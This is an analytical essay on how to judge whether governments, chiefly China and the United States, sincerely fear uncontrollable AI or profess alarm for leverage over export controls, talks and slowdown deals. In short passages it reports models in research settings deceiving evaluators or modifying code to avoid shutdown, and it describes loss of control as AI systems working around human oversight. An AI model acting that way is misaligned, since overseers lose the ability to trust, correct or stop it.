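# Why a government might feign or inflate concern about uncontrollable AI, and how to tell

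## What does it mean for a government to feign or inflate fear of uncontrollable AI?

Governments sometimes warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control. A rival government has to judge whether such a warning is sincere, because a state can benefit from expressing alarm it does not feel. For instance, it may hope to slow a competitor down or to justify a trade restriction it already wanted. But officials who assume that every such warning is propaganda will miss the real ones.

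For example, when China's president, Xi Jinping, held talks with President Donald Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026, he said that AI must stay under human control. He also said that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". Both remarks appear in the short paragraph on AI in the summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The United States guards against China in AI mainly by limiting sales of advanced chips, and China complains that these limits constrain its companies, as The Business Times reported in *'Under human control'* (2026). Xi's second remark may therefore be a request for more chips. An analyst in Washington has to judge whether Xi fears AI that nobody can control or is using the warning to make the request sound better.

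The German broadcaster DW quoted Xi using almost the same words in Shanghai in July, and he repeated the call in Shenzhen in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The phrase is therefore settled Chinese policy, but that doesn't show whether the fear is sincere, because a government could repeat the phrase out of either fear or calculation.

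### The danger, and why a rival's belief in it matters

Loss of control here means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes passive from active forms. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains that in the passive form, people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or because competitors are doing the same, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In the active form, the systems work around human oversight. Some evidence supports fear of losing control. An interview about the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026) mentions models in research settings that deceived their evaluators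 or modified code to avoid shutdown.

"Loss of control" still has no settled definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared published definitions and found them too varied to yield a common one. Some focus on control and others on oversight, and they differ on whether people could ever regain control. Two governments can therefore easily use the phrase for different fears.

A state deciding how hard to push its AI programme has to guess what its rival will do, partly from how much the rival fears AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race to AGI (AI with broad human-level abilities) is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. Racing might make sense if the opponent were certain to race, but the paper calls that implausible and adds that deterrence and cooperation can change what the opponent does.

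Whether a state should hold back from racing can depend on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back too. Suppose the state values mutual restraint at 3, racing while the rival holds back at 2, a race by both at 1, and holding back alone at 0. The numbers are invented, but their order is an assumption about what the state prefers. Let $p$ be the probability that the rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth $3p$, and racing is worth $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$, so the state should hold back if $p > 1/2$. A warning from the rival can raise $p$ above $1/2$ if the state believes it. If the warning was a sham and the rival races, the state ends up with 0. This reasoning assumes that the state prefers mutual restraint to winning. If racing against a restrained rival is worth 4 instead of 2, racing is worth $1 + 3p$, which is more than $3p$ whatever $p$ is.

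Bargaining also depends on judging whether a government's fear is real. A government that fears losing control of AI has its own reasons to want a slowdown agreement, meaning any deal that limits how fast or how far the parties develop advanced AI. A government that is pretending wants only the other side to be limited. In deterrence, a rival's actual beliefs affect how strong a threat must be. Officials who fear their own systems need little threatening to stay away from the riskiest projects, and a heavy threat could backfire by convincing them that it is unsafe to stop. Officials who fear only coming second will need a much stronger threat.

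### Five relations between belief and statement

Professed alarm is what a government says about the danger of loss of control, whatever it believes. "Believes" is a shorthand here, since a government is a lot of people who disagree; it refers to the judgement of the officials who actually decide AI policy. What they say can relate to what they think in five ways:

- Sincere alarm: the officials think the danger is about as serious as they say.
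- Inflated concern: they see some danger, but deliberately describe it as greater than they believe it to be.
- Feigned concern: they profess alarm with no matching belief behind it.
- Another fear in the same words: they are afraid, but of something else, such as terrorists with AI tools or a rival's military lead.
- Fear kept quiet: they believe in the danger and say little or nothing about it, perhaps so as not to look weak.

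An analyst who asks only whether Xi is sincere will overlook the last two. In the Chinese summary, a call to jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI comes just before the mention of human control. Misuse involves people using systems that obey them, so a government worried mostly about misuse could sincerely call for human control without having loss of control in mind.

A government's silence about uncontrollable AI is no easier to interpret than its expressions of fear. Trump has long opposed guardrails on AI, and before his talks with Xi he posted that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is". Yet the talks ended with an agreement to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Some American officials may worry more than their president's posts suggest, or they may only want a way to communicate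 about ordinary accidents.

### Lying, spinning and concealing

A government that feigns concern is lying, but one that inflates its concern often isn't. Political scientist John Mearsheimer's *Why Leaders Lie* (2011) defines lying as making a statement one knows or suspects is false, hoping others will believe it. A speaker can also lie by arranging true facts so that listeners reach a conclusion the speaker knows is wrong. Spinning means stressing convenient facts and playing down the rest, while concealing means keeping quiet about the evidence.

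A government that feigns concern about uncontrollable AI misrepresents what it believes, but the danger may still be real. Mearsheimer notes that a liar who has the facts wrong can tell the truth by accident, so he studies whether leaders are truthful rather than whether they turn out to be right. An analyst who caught a government faking its alarm would therefore learn nothing about AI itself.

Inflated concern is more often spin. A minister might cite every test in which a model resisted shutdown and never mention the tests in which models complied. None of these statements would be false, but claiming more certainty than the minister has would be a lie. Mearsheimer's leading example is a lie of this kind. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, senior American officials said they knew with complete certainty that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They could have sincerely suspected that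 the weapons existed and still have lied about how much they knew.

Mearsheimer found less lying between states than he had expected. He thinks leaders who want to deceive usually prefer spin and concealment, because nobody likes being called a liar and it is hard to lie without getting caught. If he is right, governments should inflate concern more often than they feign it. Inflated concern should also be easier to detect, since listeners can ask what the speaker left out and do their own research. Governments with access to their own advanced models can do this best, and the two that matter most here both have such access.

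### Exaggeration that the speaker believes

A frightening speech may contain no deception. In *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Brett Rosenberg separates threat inflation from threat emphasis. Officials who inflate a threat knowingly exaggerate it to persuade. Officials who emphasise a threat believe it is massive and appeal to fear so that others will act. Rosenberg admits that the two can be hard to tell apart without knowing the speaker's intentions, and they can also mix. In 1947 President Harry Truman's administration truly feared for Greece but exaggerated the threat. Truman wanted money from Congress to hold off communist movements in Greece and Türkiye, and he presented the request to a war-weary public as a defence against communism everywhere. Dean Acheson, his secretary of state, later conceded that the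 rhetoric sometimes had to be "clearer than truth".

Rosenberg's paper sets aside misperception, in which officials misjudge a threat and then describe it as they see it. These cases are hard to tell from pretence because the statement goes beyond the evidence even though the speaker is honest. Power may be one source of such errors. In *The Damocles Delusion* (2025), the political scientist Caleb Pomeroy argues that feeling powerful makes people rely more on gut instinct and prior beliefs, and that they see bigger threats as a result. This contradicts the usual assumption in international relations that strong states feel safer.

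Pomeroy tested this with survey experiments in both countries. In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Pomeroy randomly assigned them to lead either a country much more powerful than the neighbour, with a 90 per cent chance of destroying the nuclear programme in a strike, or a country of similar power, with a 10 per cent chance of doing so. Both groups read that there was a 10 per cent chance the neighbour would eventually use its nuclear weapons against them, but the group leading the more powerful country rated the threat 0.25 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

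The American version, run in May 2024 with 1,434 adults, added a group whose country was much weaker than its neighbour. It also left the neighbour's motives unclear and said only that the neighbour might be developing nuclear weapons. Respondents in the powerful group agreed more strongly than those in the weak group that a neighbour building such weapons probably had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. They were also more confident in their assessment, by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

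These effects are small, around 3 or 4 per cent of the range of the scales for perceived threat and hostile intent. The respondents came from convenience samples of the public, and the treatment changed two things at once, since the powerful countries also had the better military option. For evidence on elites, Pomeroy uses a 2020 survey of 245 Russian officials and other prominent Russians. Those who felt that Russia's power had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats, though the correlation doesn't show which feeling came first.

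The experiments were not about AI. If the finding applies to AI at all, it probably applies more to how a powerful state sees its rival's AI programme than to how it sees a machine that disobeys everyone. There is also no correct score out of ten for a 10 per cent risk, so "inflate" should be read as Pomeroy uses it, to mean a departure from what standard theory predicts. Still, the experiments make it unsafe to infer that a government is pretending just because its warning exceeds the evidence. Analysts should be most cautious about that inference when the government feels strong or believes that its power is rising.

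### Why a motive does not prove pretence

The same caution applies to motives, which can make a government's professed alarm uninformative without showing that it is feigned. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that Beijing truly fears loss of control at 40 per cent, and thinks alarm is so useful to Beijing that it would be 90 per cent likely to profess it whether or not it felt any. When Beijing professes alarm, the analyst's estimate should stay at 40 per cent, because the statement was equally likely in both cases. "They would say that anyway" is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, which may point either way.

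A government can also be sincerely concerned about a threat and use it for other ends. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the Eisenhower administration and its allies in Congress used the shock to pass a large education bill, which they named the National Defense Education Act. According to Rosenberg, the bill's supporters all wanted to strengthen American research, partly to compete with the Soviet Union, but they also had differing domestic aims for education. They did care about the Soviet threat, so asking whether they "really" cared would not reveal that they also used it.

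A pretext is different from feigned concern. It is a stated reason for a policy that hides the real one, and the stated reason can be a fear the government actually has. For example, a government might sincerely fear losing control of AI, but restrict chip sales purely to protect its own industry and falsely cite the fear as its reason.

### The American lead and export controls

Here the leading state is the country ahead in advanced AI, currently the United States, and the trailing state is a rival that hopes to catch up, currently China. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces a count in which American developers produced 64.5 per cent of the world's notable AI models in 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2 per cent. This count doesn't measure how far behind the best Chinese models are. According to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, the American developer Anthropic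 warned in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories could narrow the gap to a few months by exploiting loopholes in American rules, renting computing power abroad and training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has its own motive for giving the warning.

These rules are export controls, legal limits on selling AI chips, chipmaking equipment or related technology abroad. They matter because developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train the strongest models. By the time Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington had eased the rules for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, while keeping tight control of high-end AI chips and advanced chipmaking machines, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The Next Web reported that shortly before the meeting, Washington cleared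 about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. By the middle of the year, none had reportedly arrived because the Chinese Communist Party had restricted the purchases, as CSIS explained in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

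## What could a trailing state gain by professing alarm?

Professed alarm might help a trailing state persuade the leading state to slow down. It might also open talks in which the trailing state can ask for chips or pick up technical knowledge. A state willing to cheat could sign limits and then break them while the leader keeps them. Americans who distrust Beijing have raised all these possibilities.

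### Slowing the leader

A warning from abroad can slow the leading state by changing its domestic debate. Some officials and companies there may already want a slowdown agreement because they fear losing control of AI. Their opponents can reply that the rival would never stop. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument on 8 September 2026, in a remark quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

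If Beijing says it is frightened too and offers to negotiate, Bessent's reply becomes weaker. Supporters of a slowdown gain influence, and Washington may accept limits it would otherwise refuse. Those limits would probably bind the leading state first, since it is closer to the capabilities they restrict.

According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the big American companies are racing to build AGI, while Chinese companies mostly follow state guidance to apply AI in particular industries. Beijing can therefore also argue that the danger is American and that the Americans should be the ones to stop. The article includes a warning that Beijing could stress how far behind it is to win easier terms. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration, which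 both led to agreements that Washington now thinks hurt American companies. Even at Anthropic, which favours diplomacy with China, some people worry that Beijing could use its lag to constrain American industry. Western officials had similar suspicions about Soviet disarmament proposals during the Cold War.

The trade and cybersecurity precedents are weak evidence of pretence. Washington came to regret both agreements, but neither shows that Beijing won concessions by feigning fear.

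### Which deals would close the gap

How much a slowdown would help the trailing state depends on the form of the deal. Chris McGuire, who led policy on China and AI at President Joe Biden's National Security Council, puts China eight months behind the United States in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Take that gap, and assume that both countries would normally advance at the same pace. Capability can then be measured in months of progress at the normal pace. If the leader moves at $a$ times that pace and the trailing state at $b$ times, the gap after $t$ months is

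$$G(t) = 8 + (a - b)t$$

The trailing state catches up only if $b$ is greater than $a$, and it then needs $8/(b-a)$ months.

| Arrangement | Leader's pace | Trailing state's pace | Gap after a year | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 1 | 1 | 8 months | Never |
| Ceiling at the leader's present level | 0 | 1 until it reaches the ceiling | None | After 8 months |
| Freeze on both | 0 | 0 | 8 months | Never |
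| Both halve their pace | 1/2 | 1/2 | 8 months | Never |
| Only the leader halves its pace | 1/2 | 1 | 2 months | After 16 months |
| Leader halves its pace, chip controls cut the rival's to a quarter | 1/2 | 1/4 | 11 months | Never |

A ceiling set at the leader's present level favors the trailing state, though it looks fair because the same limit applies to both sides. The leader has to stop at once, while a state eight months behind can continue at full speed until it catches up. A freeze preserves the gap. If both sides halve their pace, the trailing state needs sixteen months to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader has made another eight months' worth of progress.

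If the leader alone halves its pace, the trailing state catches up in sixteen months. The United States would be unlikely to sign a treaty that slowed only itself, but it could put itself in the same position by regulating its own companies and hoping that China would follow.

Chip controls can make a slowdown benefit the leader. If the leader halves its pace while the controls cut the rival's to a quarter, the gap grows to eleven months after a year. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for both slower AI development and continued restrictions on China's chip purchases, and China's Foreign Ministry responded by complaining about "fearmongering".

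A trailing state that only pretends to be afraid should therefore push for a ceiling and have little interest in a freeze, because an eight-month freeze would delay its own progress by eight months without bringing it any closer to the leader. A frightened trailing state might also prefer a ceiling, since a freeze would keep it behind, but it should accept a freeze if the alternative is no deal.

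The model treats capability as a single number, although the two countries are partly pursuing different things, and it holds each side's pace constant. If AI increasingly speeds up AI research, the leader could pull away without a deal, and a delay could be valuable to the trailing state even if the gap stayed the same. China could use the time to build up its own chip industry. But a trailing state that learns by copying would slow down when the leader did, because it would have less to copy. A slowdown by the leader alone would then close the gap later than the table suggests, if at all.

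Even if its models were as good as American ones, China would still have less power because its limited computing capacity means it could run far fewer copies of them. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year.

### Trading safety talks for chips

A trailing state can also trade its cooperation for concessions. The leader wants something it can't get alone, such as a promise that its rival will test models before releasing them. The trailing state shows enough concern to get a meeting, then asks for looser export controls in return. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this bargain "chips for safety". In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he writes that Washington rejected it in 2024 and should do so again.

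Professing alarm helps with this bargain only up to a point. A government that says it is terrified of losing control of its own AI can hardly demand something in return for making that AI safer. It would get better terms by seeming calm while the leading state was frightened.

Knowledge is easier to get than chips because the leader may give it away without meaning to. Before the first official talks on AI between the two governments, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that a key motive for China to take part was that it believed it could gain insight and influence through international discussions of AI.

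The United States can learn from such talks too. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, as saying that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Still, the side that is behind usually has more to learn about how to build strong models.

### What safety work can leak

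How much a rival could learn depends on the kind of safety work. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four kinds: testing models, building shared infrastructure, developing verification methods and writing common protocols. For each, they asked whether cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

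Safety testing can reveal a lot to a rival, because testers have to draw out a model's best performance to learn how dangerous it could be. This is called elicitation, and a simple example is telling a model to "think step by step". That instruction improves performance on many tasks, and developers have written it into the standing instructions of some models. A rival that learned a new elicitation technique in a safety meeting could use it to improve its own models' performance. A test that scores a dangerous ability would also give the rival a way to measure its progress towards that ability. Tests of a model's skill at cyberattacks may also require secret information.

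Shared infrastructure could include a joint computing cluster for safety research. A partner could use the cluster for other work or plant a backdoor in it. A country short of advanced chips might value access to the cluster more than any of the research findings. Shared software for running tests is less risky, and Bucknall and colleagues think many such tools would expose no national secrets.

Verification is safer because it usually checks a claim that one side has already made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. Confirming the amount doesn't show anyone how to train a better model. Inspectors could still learn about the hardware in a data centre and how its owner protects it. A partner that helped design the verification system could also hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the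 open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, probably leak the least information, since they mostly record what both sides already know. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed a system of incident alerts to Chinese officials in September 2026. That system seems to belong in this category too, if the alerts say what happened without explaining how the model works.

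These are reasoned judgements about what could leak, and the study didn't measure how much has leaked. China may also need less help than the worry implies. The Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer notes that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. Singer still thinks the two sides should keep some things to themselves, including how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data.

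### Signing limits and breaking them

A trailing state that plans to cheat wants strict limits and weak inspection. It professes alarm to make its promise to stop sound believable, signs the agreement, and continues in secret while the leader stops. In the example above, a trailing state that kept up its full pace during a freeze would catch up after eight months and lead by four months after a year.

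The leader can reduce this gain by discovering the breach early. If it found out after three months and immediately resumed work, the gap would have shrunk from eight months to five. Secrecy would probably also slow the cheat down. At a quarter of the normal pace, a hidden programme would need 32 months to catch up with a frozen leader.

McGuire believes that nobody could verify an agreement limiting Chinese AI and that China would be unlikely to keep it. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also sees verification as a serious problem, because algorithms are much harder to count than missiles and it is much harder to work out everything they can do. Yet he concludes that the two governments should start negotiating now, partly because arms control took decades to develop.

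Some people in Washington already suspect China of hiding an AGI programme. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that people there find it hard to believe China isn't focused on AGI, and wonder whether its talk of practical applications is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". But according to the newspaper, most insiders think Beijing's guidance to its companies reflects its real intentions.

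A breach wouldn't prove that Beijing had signed in bad faith, either. In April 2026 a White House memo accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, but it didn't accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the copying. Officials could sincerely sign a limit and then fail to enforce it on their companies, and the leading state would still lose ground.

### McGuire's case against Beijing

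McGuire argues that Beijing has long wanted talks on AI safety because it sees them as a way to get technology. He thinks its AI policy comes mainly from a fear of falling further behind the United States. He points out that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called American export controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. He also cites chip smuggling and the copying of American models.

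McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia during the first Trump administration, adds that China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. He thinks this attitude persists partly because China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened Washington and Moscow into their first agreements.

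The strategists' view supports only part of his case. If Chinese officials see limits as a tool of the strong, they have a reason to refuse or break them. But they would also be unlikely to see a slowdown agreement as a way to restrain the leading state. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see an American proposal for limits "as being a trap", which sounds more like fear of being deceived than a plan to deceive.

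McGuire wants Washington to hold narrow talks on safety while closing every loophole in its export controls, which he thinks could widen the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months. Beijing would then have reason to want limits on American AI and would keep its side of a deal for fear that Washington would catch it cheating. This might work, but it would make Chinese warnings harder to interpret, because a government that wanted limits out of fear of American power would have an even stronger motive to talk about uncontrollable AI, whether or not it believed in the danger.

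### What happened in Geneva

Much of McGuire's case rests on a meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the first talks between the US and Chinese governments on AI. Biden and Xi had agreed in California the previous November that such talks were needed. According to McGuire, the United States sent leading technical experts who explained what the greatest shared risks were, and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

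Others broadly support him. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Singer also writes that the Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. He attributes the failure to the two sides expecting different conversations.

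The official records are less one-sided. The White House (2024) statement lists Chinese participants from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the state planning commission, as well as foreign policy officials. They may not have been technical experts, but "diplomats" is too narrow a description. According to The Japan Times (2024), the talks lasted seven hours, with about nine officials on each side, so there was time to discuss more than chips.

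According to the Chinese statement, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, both governments presented their views on the risks of AI and how to manage them. China also expressed its "stern stance" on American restrictions. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI. Official statements tend to make meetings sound more productive than they were, but both statements report that the sides discussed risk.

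Beijing wasn't clearly out of order in raising export controls at the Geneva talks. A senior White House official had said beforehand that the talks would focus on risk and safety, but that each side could also "directly communicate respective areas of concern", according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. Chip controls were an obvious concern for Beijing.

Sullivan says the meeting produced no significant results, although the two sides identified critical risks that needed more work. He told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed convinced that AI required some cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans. Sullivan thought loss of control seemed abstract to Chinese officials because they weren't focused on AGI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that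 China is uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks, and says it didn't fall behind by choice.

Even if McGuire's account is correct, Geneva is poor evidence of feigned concern. A government that wanted to use fear of uncontrollable AI to get chips should have professed that fear, but the Chinese officials reportedly dismissed it. Their behaviour suggests that in 2024 they cared a lot about chips and little about loss of control, and didn't try hard to hide either.

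Beijing now says much more about keeping AI under human control. Its officials may have become more worried as the technology advanced. Sullivan thinks their sense of urgency has grown, and Singer notes that China has begun to invest more in safety. Chinese officials may also have noticed that American officials are more receptive to alarm than to complaints about chips. Their statements in Geneva fit both explanations.

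### Can a government complain about chips and still be afraid?

Chinese officials would object to chip controls whether or not they feared losing control of AI, so their objections alone are weak evidence about their fear. Talks on AI are also hard to separate from the rest of the relationship, as RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out after the Geneva meeting.

Some Chinese commentators openly pair calls for US-Chinese cooperation on AI governance with attacks on American chip controls. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, did so in a June 2026 commentary, according to the South China Morning Post. This could be an attempt to get the controls loosened, but a government that was afraid of AI could have published the same text. Some safety research also needs a lot of computing power, so even a request for chips can come from an honest concern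 about safety.

Whether Beijing cooperates when no chips are on offer would be better evidence. It did so in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Sullivan, the statement took more than a year to negotiate, and China agreed to it in the same year that Washington rejected trading chips for safety. But neither side had to give up much. McGuire supports the statement but doesn't think it is a model for harder agreements, because neither country would willingly give up AI in any other military role.

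The 2026 talks also went ahead without addressing chip export controls. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) reported that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said after the Beijing summit in May that the two sides had not discussed the controls there. They still agreed to resume official talks on AI, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). In September, Washington also kept export controls out of Bessent's proposal for incident alerts, shortly before Trump and Xi agreed on their incident channel.

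China may want American chips less than it used to, as its restrictions on H200 purchases suggest. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that Chinese leaders would rather accept weaker domestic chips for a while than depend on the United States permanently. In November he expected Washington to tighten its controls and the safety talks to continue anyway. If Beijing stays in the talks as the controls tighten, it will be harder to argue that it joined only to get chips.

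Access to technology still matters, though, because even a country that wants to make its own chips benefits from foreign chipmaking machines. The Chinese columnist Chen Xia, whom Asia Times quoted in July 2026, listed access to technology and looser export controls among the things that China "truly cares about". China also gives up little by talking, since a channel for reporting incidents places no limit on its AI development. McGuire mainly doubts whether Beijing would accept such a limit and keep to it, and none of the agreements so far has tested that.

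## What could a leading state gain by professing alarm?

The leading state could also use fear of uncontrollable AI. Washington wants other countries to help enforce its limits on chip sales to China. If American officials said the limits protected everyone from uncontrollable AI, the policy might sound less like an attempt to stay ahead. Chinese critics have accused Washington of something close to this, but the reasons American officials published with their chip rules concern other dangers.

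### How alarm could protect a lead

A government has to give a reason for export controls, and the reason affects how far the controls can reach. If the stated danger is the Chinese army, a Chinese hospital should still be able to buy chips. But if it is an AI system that escapes its operators, any large computing cluster could be the source, whoever owns it and whatever it is for. Officials would no longer have to show that a buyer had military ties, and they could claim to be protecting Chinese people along with everyone else.

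Alarm could also help Washington recruit allies. American controls achieve little if other countries sell China the same goods. *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, describes how Washington has extended its rules to products made in Taiwan and involved the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These countries lose sales as a result. A Dutch minister would probably find it easier to defend that loss as protection against a common danger than as help for American companies.

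Open models are another possible target. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and alter them, and nobody can recall them. A government that professed alarm about loss of control could demand a ban on open models, which would hurt Chinese developers that publish theirs. It could give the same reason for stopping foreigners from renting American chips or using the strongest American models.

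Finally, the leader could propose a freeze. If both states halted equally, the leader would keep its eight-month lead while appearing cautious. This would appeal most to a leader that expected its rival to catch up.

But professing alarm is awkward for a leading state, because the most advanced systems are its own. Foreign governments would ask why American companies were still building them, and Washington would have to either accept limits at home or argue that only its own laboratories could be trusted. Warnings about the Chinese army don't create this problem, so a leading state that only wants to hold back its rival should usually prefer them.

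### The Chinese accusation

In March 2025 Washington put more than 50 China-based companies on its export control list, saying they sought AI and other advanced technology for military purposes. The next day Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published a commentary titled *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025). It accused Washington of calling China a threat, and then suppressing it, whenever China looked likely to overtake the United States in a field. It also likened American chip controls to American restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles.

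This is an accusation of exaggerating the danger from China, not of feigning fear of AI itself. The phrase "loss of control" does appear in the commentary, but it refers to America's weakening control over the AI industry. Its main expert, Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also undercuts the idea of a pretext. He said it was more accurate to describe the United States as being in "a state of panic over China's AI development", which implies real fear.

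Xiao Qian, a scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, came closer to making the charge in April 2026. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, she argued that Washington had moved from AI safety towards strategic competition. She wrote that talk of safety continued but was "increasingly fused with national security considerations", and that slowing competitors was becoming as important to Washington as leading them. She feared that warnings about security would become "tools of exclusion", including against developing countries.

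Xiao's example was distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. American officials and companies had warned that people could misuse distilled models for cyberattacks, disinformation or war. Xiao thought these warnings turned a technical and legal dispute into a security matter, but she didn't claim that the Americans were lying. The day after her essay appeared, the State Department told its diplomats to raise Chinese distillation with foreign governments, according to a Reuters report quoted in the introduction to a republished version of the essay. Washington was seeking support abroad by accusing China of theft.

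The Chinese government has also challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026), a law article on the controls, argues that ordinary commercial chips and models don't qualify for the security exception in trade law. That dispute, too, is about whether America's security reasons justify its trade restrictions, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone in Washington fears uncontrollable AI.

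### The reasons in the chip rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes American export controls and publishes its reasons with each rule. Its first broad chip rule was *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Its most ambitious was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office. The Trump administration paused that rule in May 2025 and issued guidance to exporters (Mondaq, *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*). The administration has since written its own rules.

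| Date | What Washington did | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction, intelligence gathering, surveillance and other human rights abuses |
| January 2025 | Expanded chip controls worldwide and restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models | Military and intelligence uses, weapons of mass destruction made by non-experts, cyberattacks, mass surveillance |
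| May 2025 | Warned exporters about chips for training AI models in China and other countries under American arms embargoes | Military intelligence, weapons of mass destruction |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case | American technological superiority and leadership in AI |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries | Evasion of existing controls, national security |

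These reasons do not include AI escaping human control. In 2022 the bureau wrote that China was using supercomputers to improve its calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also mentioned autonomous military systems, such as those used for radar and jamming, because it worried they would make the Chinese army stronger.

Concern about loss of control would most likely appear in the January 2025 rule, since it covered AI models as well as chips. The bureau's main example of the risks of advanced models was a model trained on chemical or biological data that could help amateurs make a weapon. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House fact sheet issued with the rule, warned about powerful AI "in the wrong hands", but loss of control could happen in anyone's hands, including a careful American company's.

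The Biden administration did cite loss of control elsewhere, in its October 2023 executive order on AI. The order defined powerful "dual-use" models partly by the serious risks they could pose, and one of its three examples was a model that evades human control through deception. It required American developers of such models to report their safety tests to the government. Officials thus cited loss of control when they imposed duties on their own companies and other dangers when they restricted China, which is the reverse of what one would expect if the alarm had been a pretext for containing China.

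Officials could also have used the rule to restrict open models, but they didn't. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the rule controlled the most advanced closed weights but exempted weights that anyone could freely obtain. This is only modest evidence about their motives, because Washington became much more concerned about Chinese open models after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a week later. By March, according to Global Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was urging tighter controls on open models, especially Chinese ones.

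The newest rule mentions superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without treating it as dangerous in itself. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials described superintelligence as a field that America leads. They said the rule would stop Chinese companies from evading the controls by using data centres in third countries.

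The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might divert them. But it exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This design makes sense if the aim is to keep chips from China, but it would do little to stop an AI system from disobeying its American owner.

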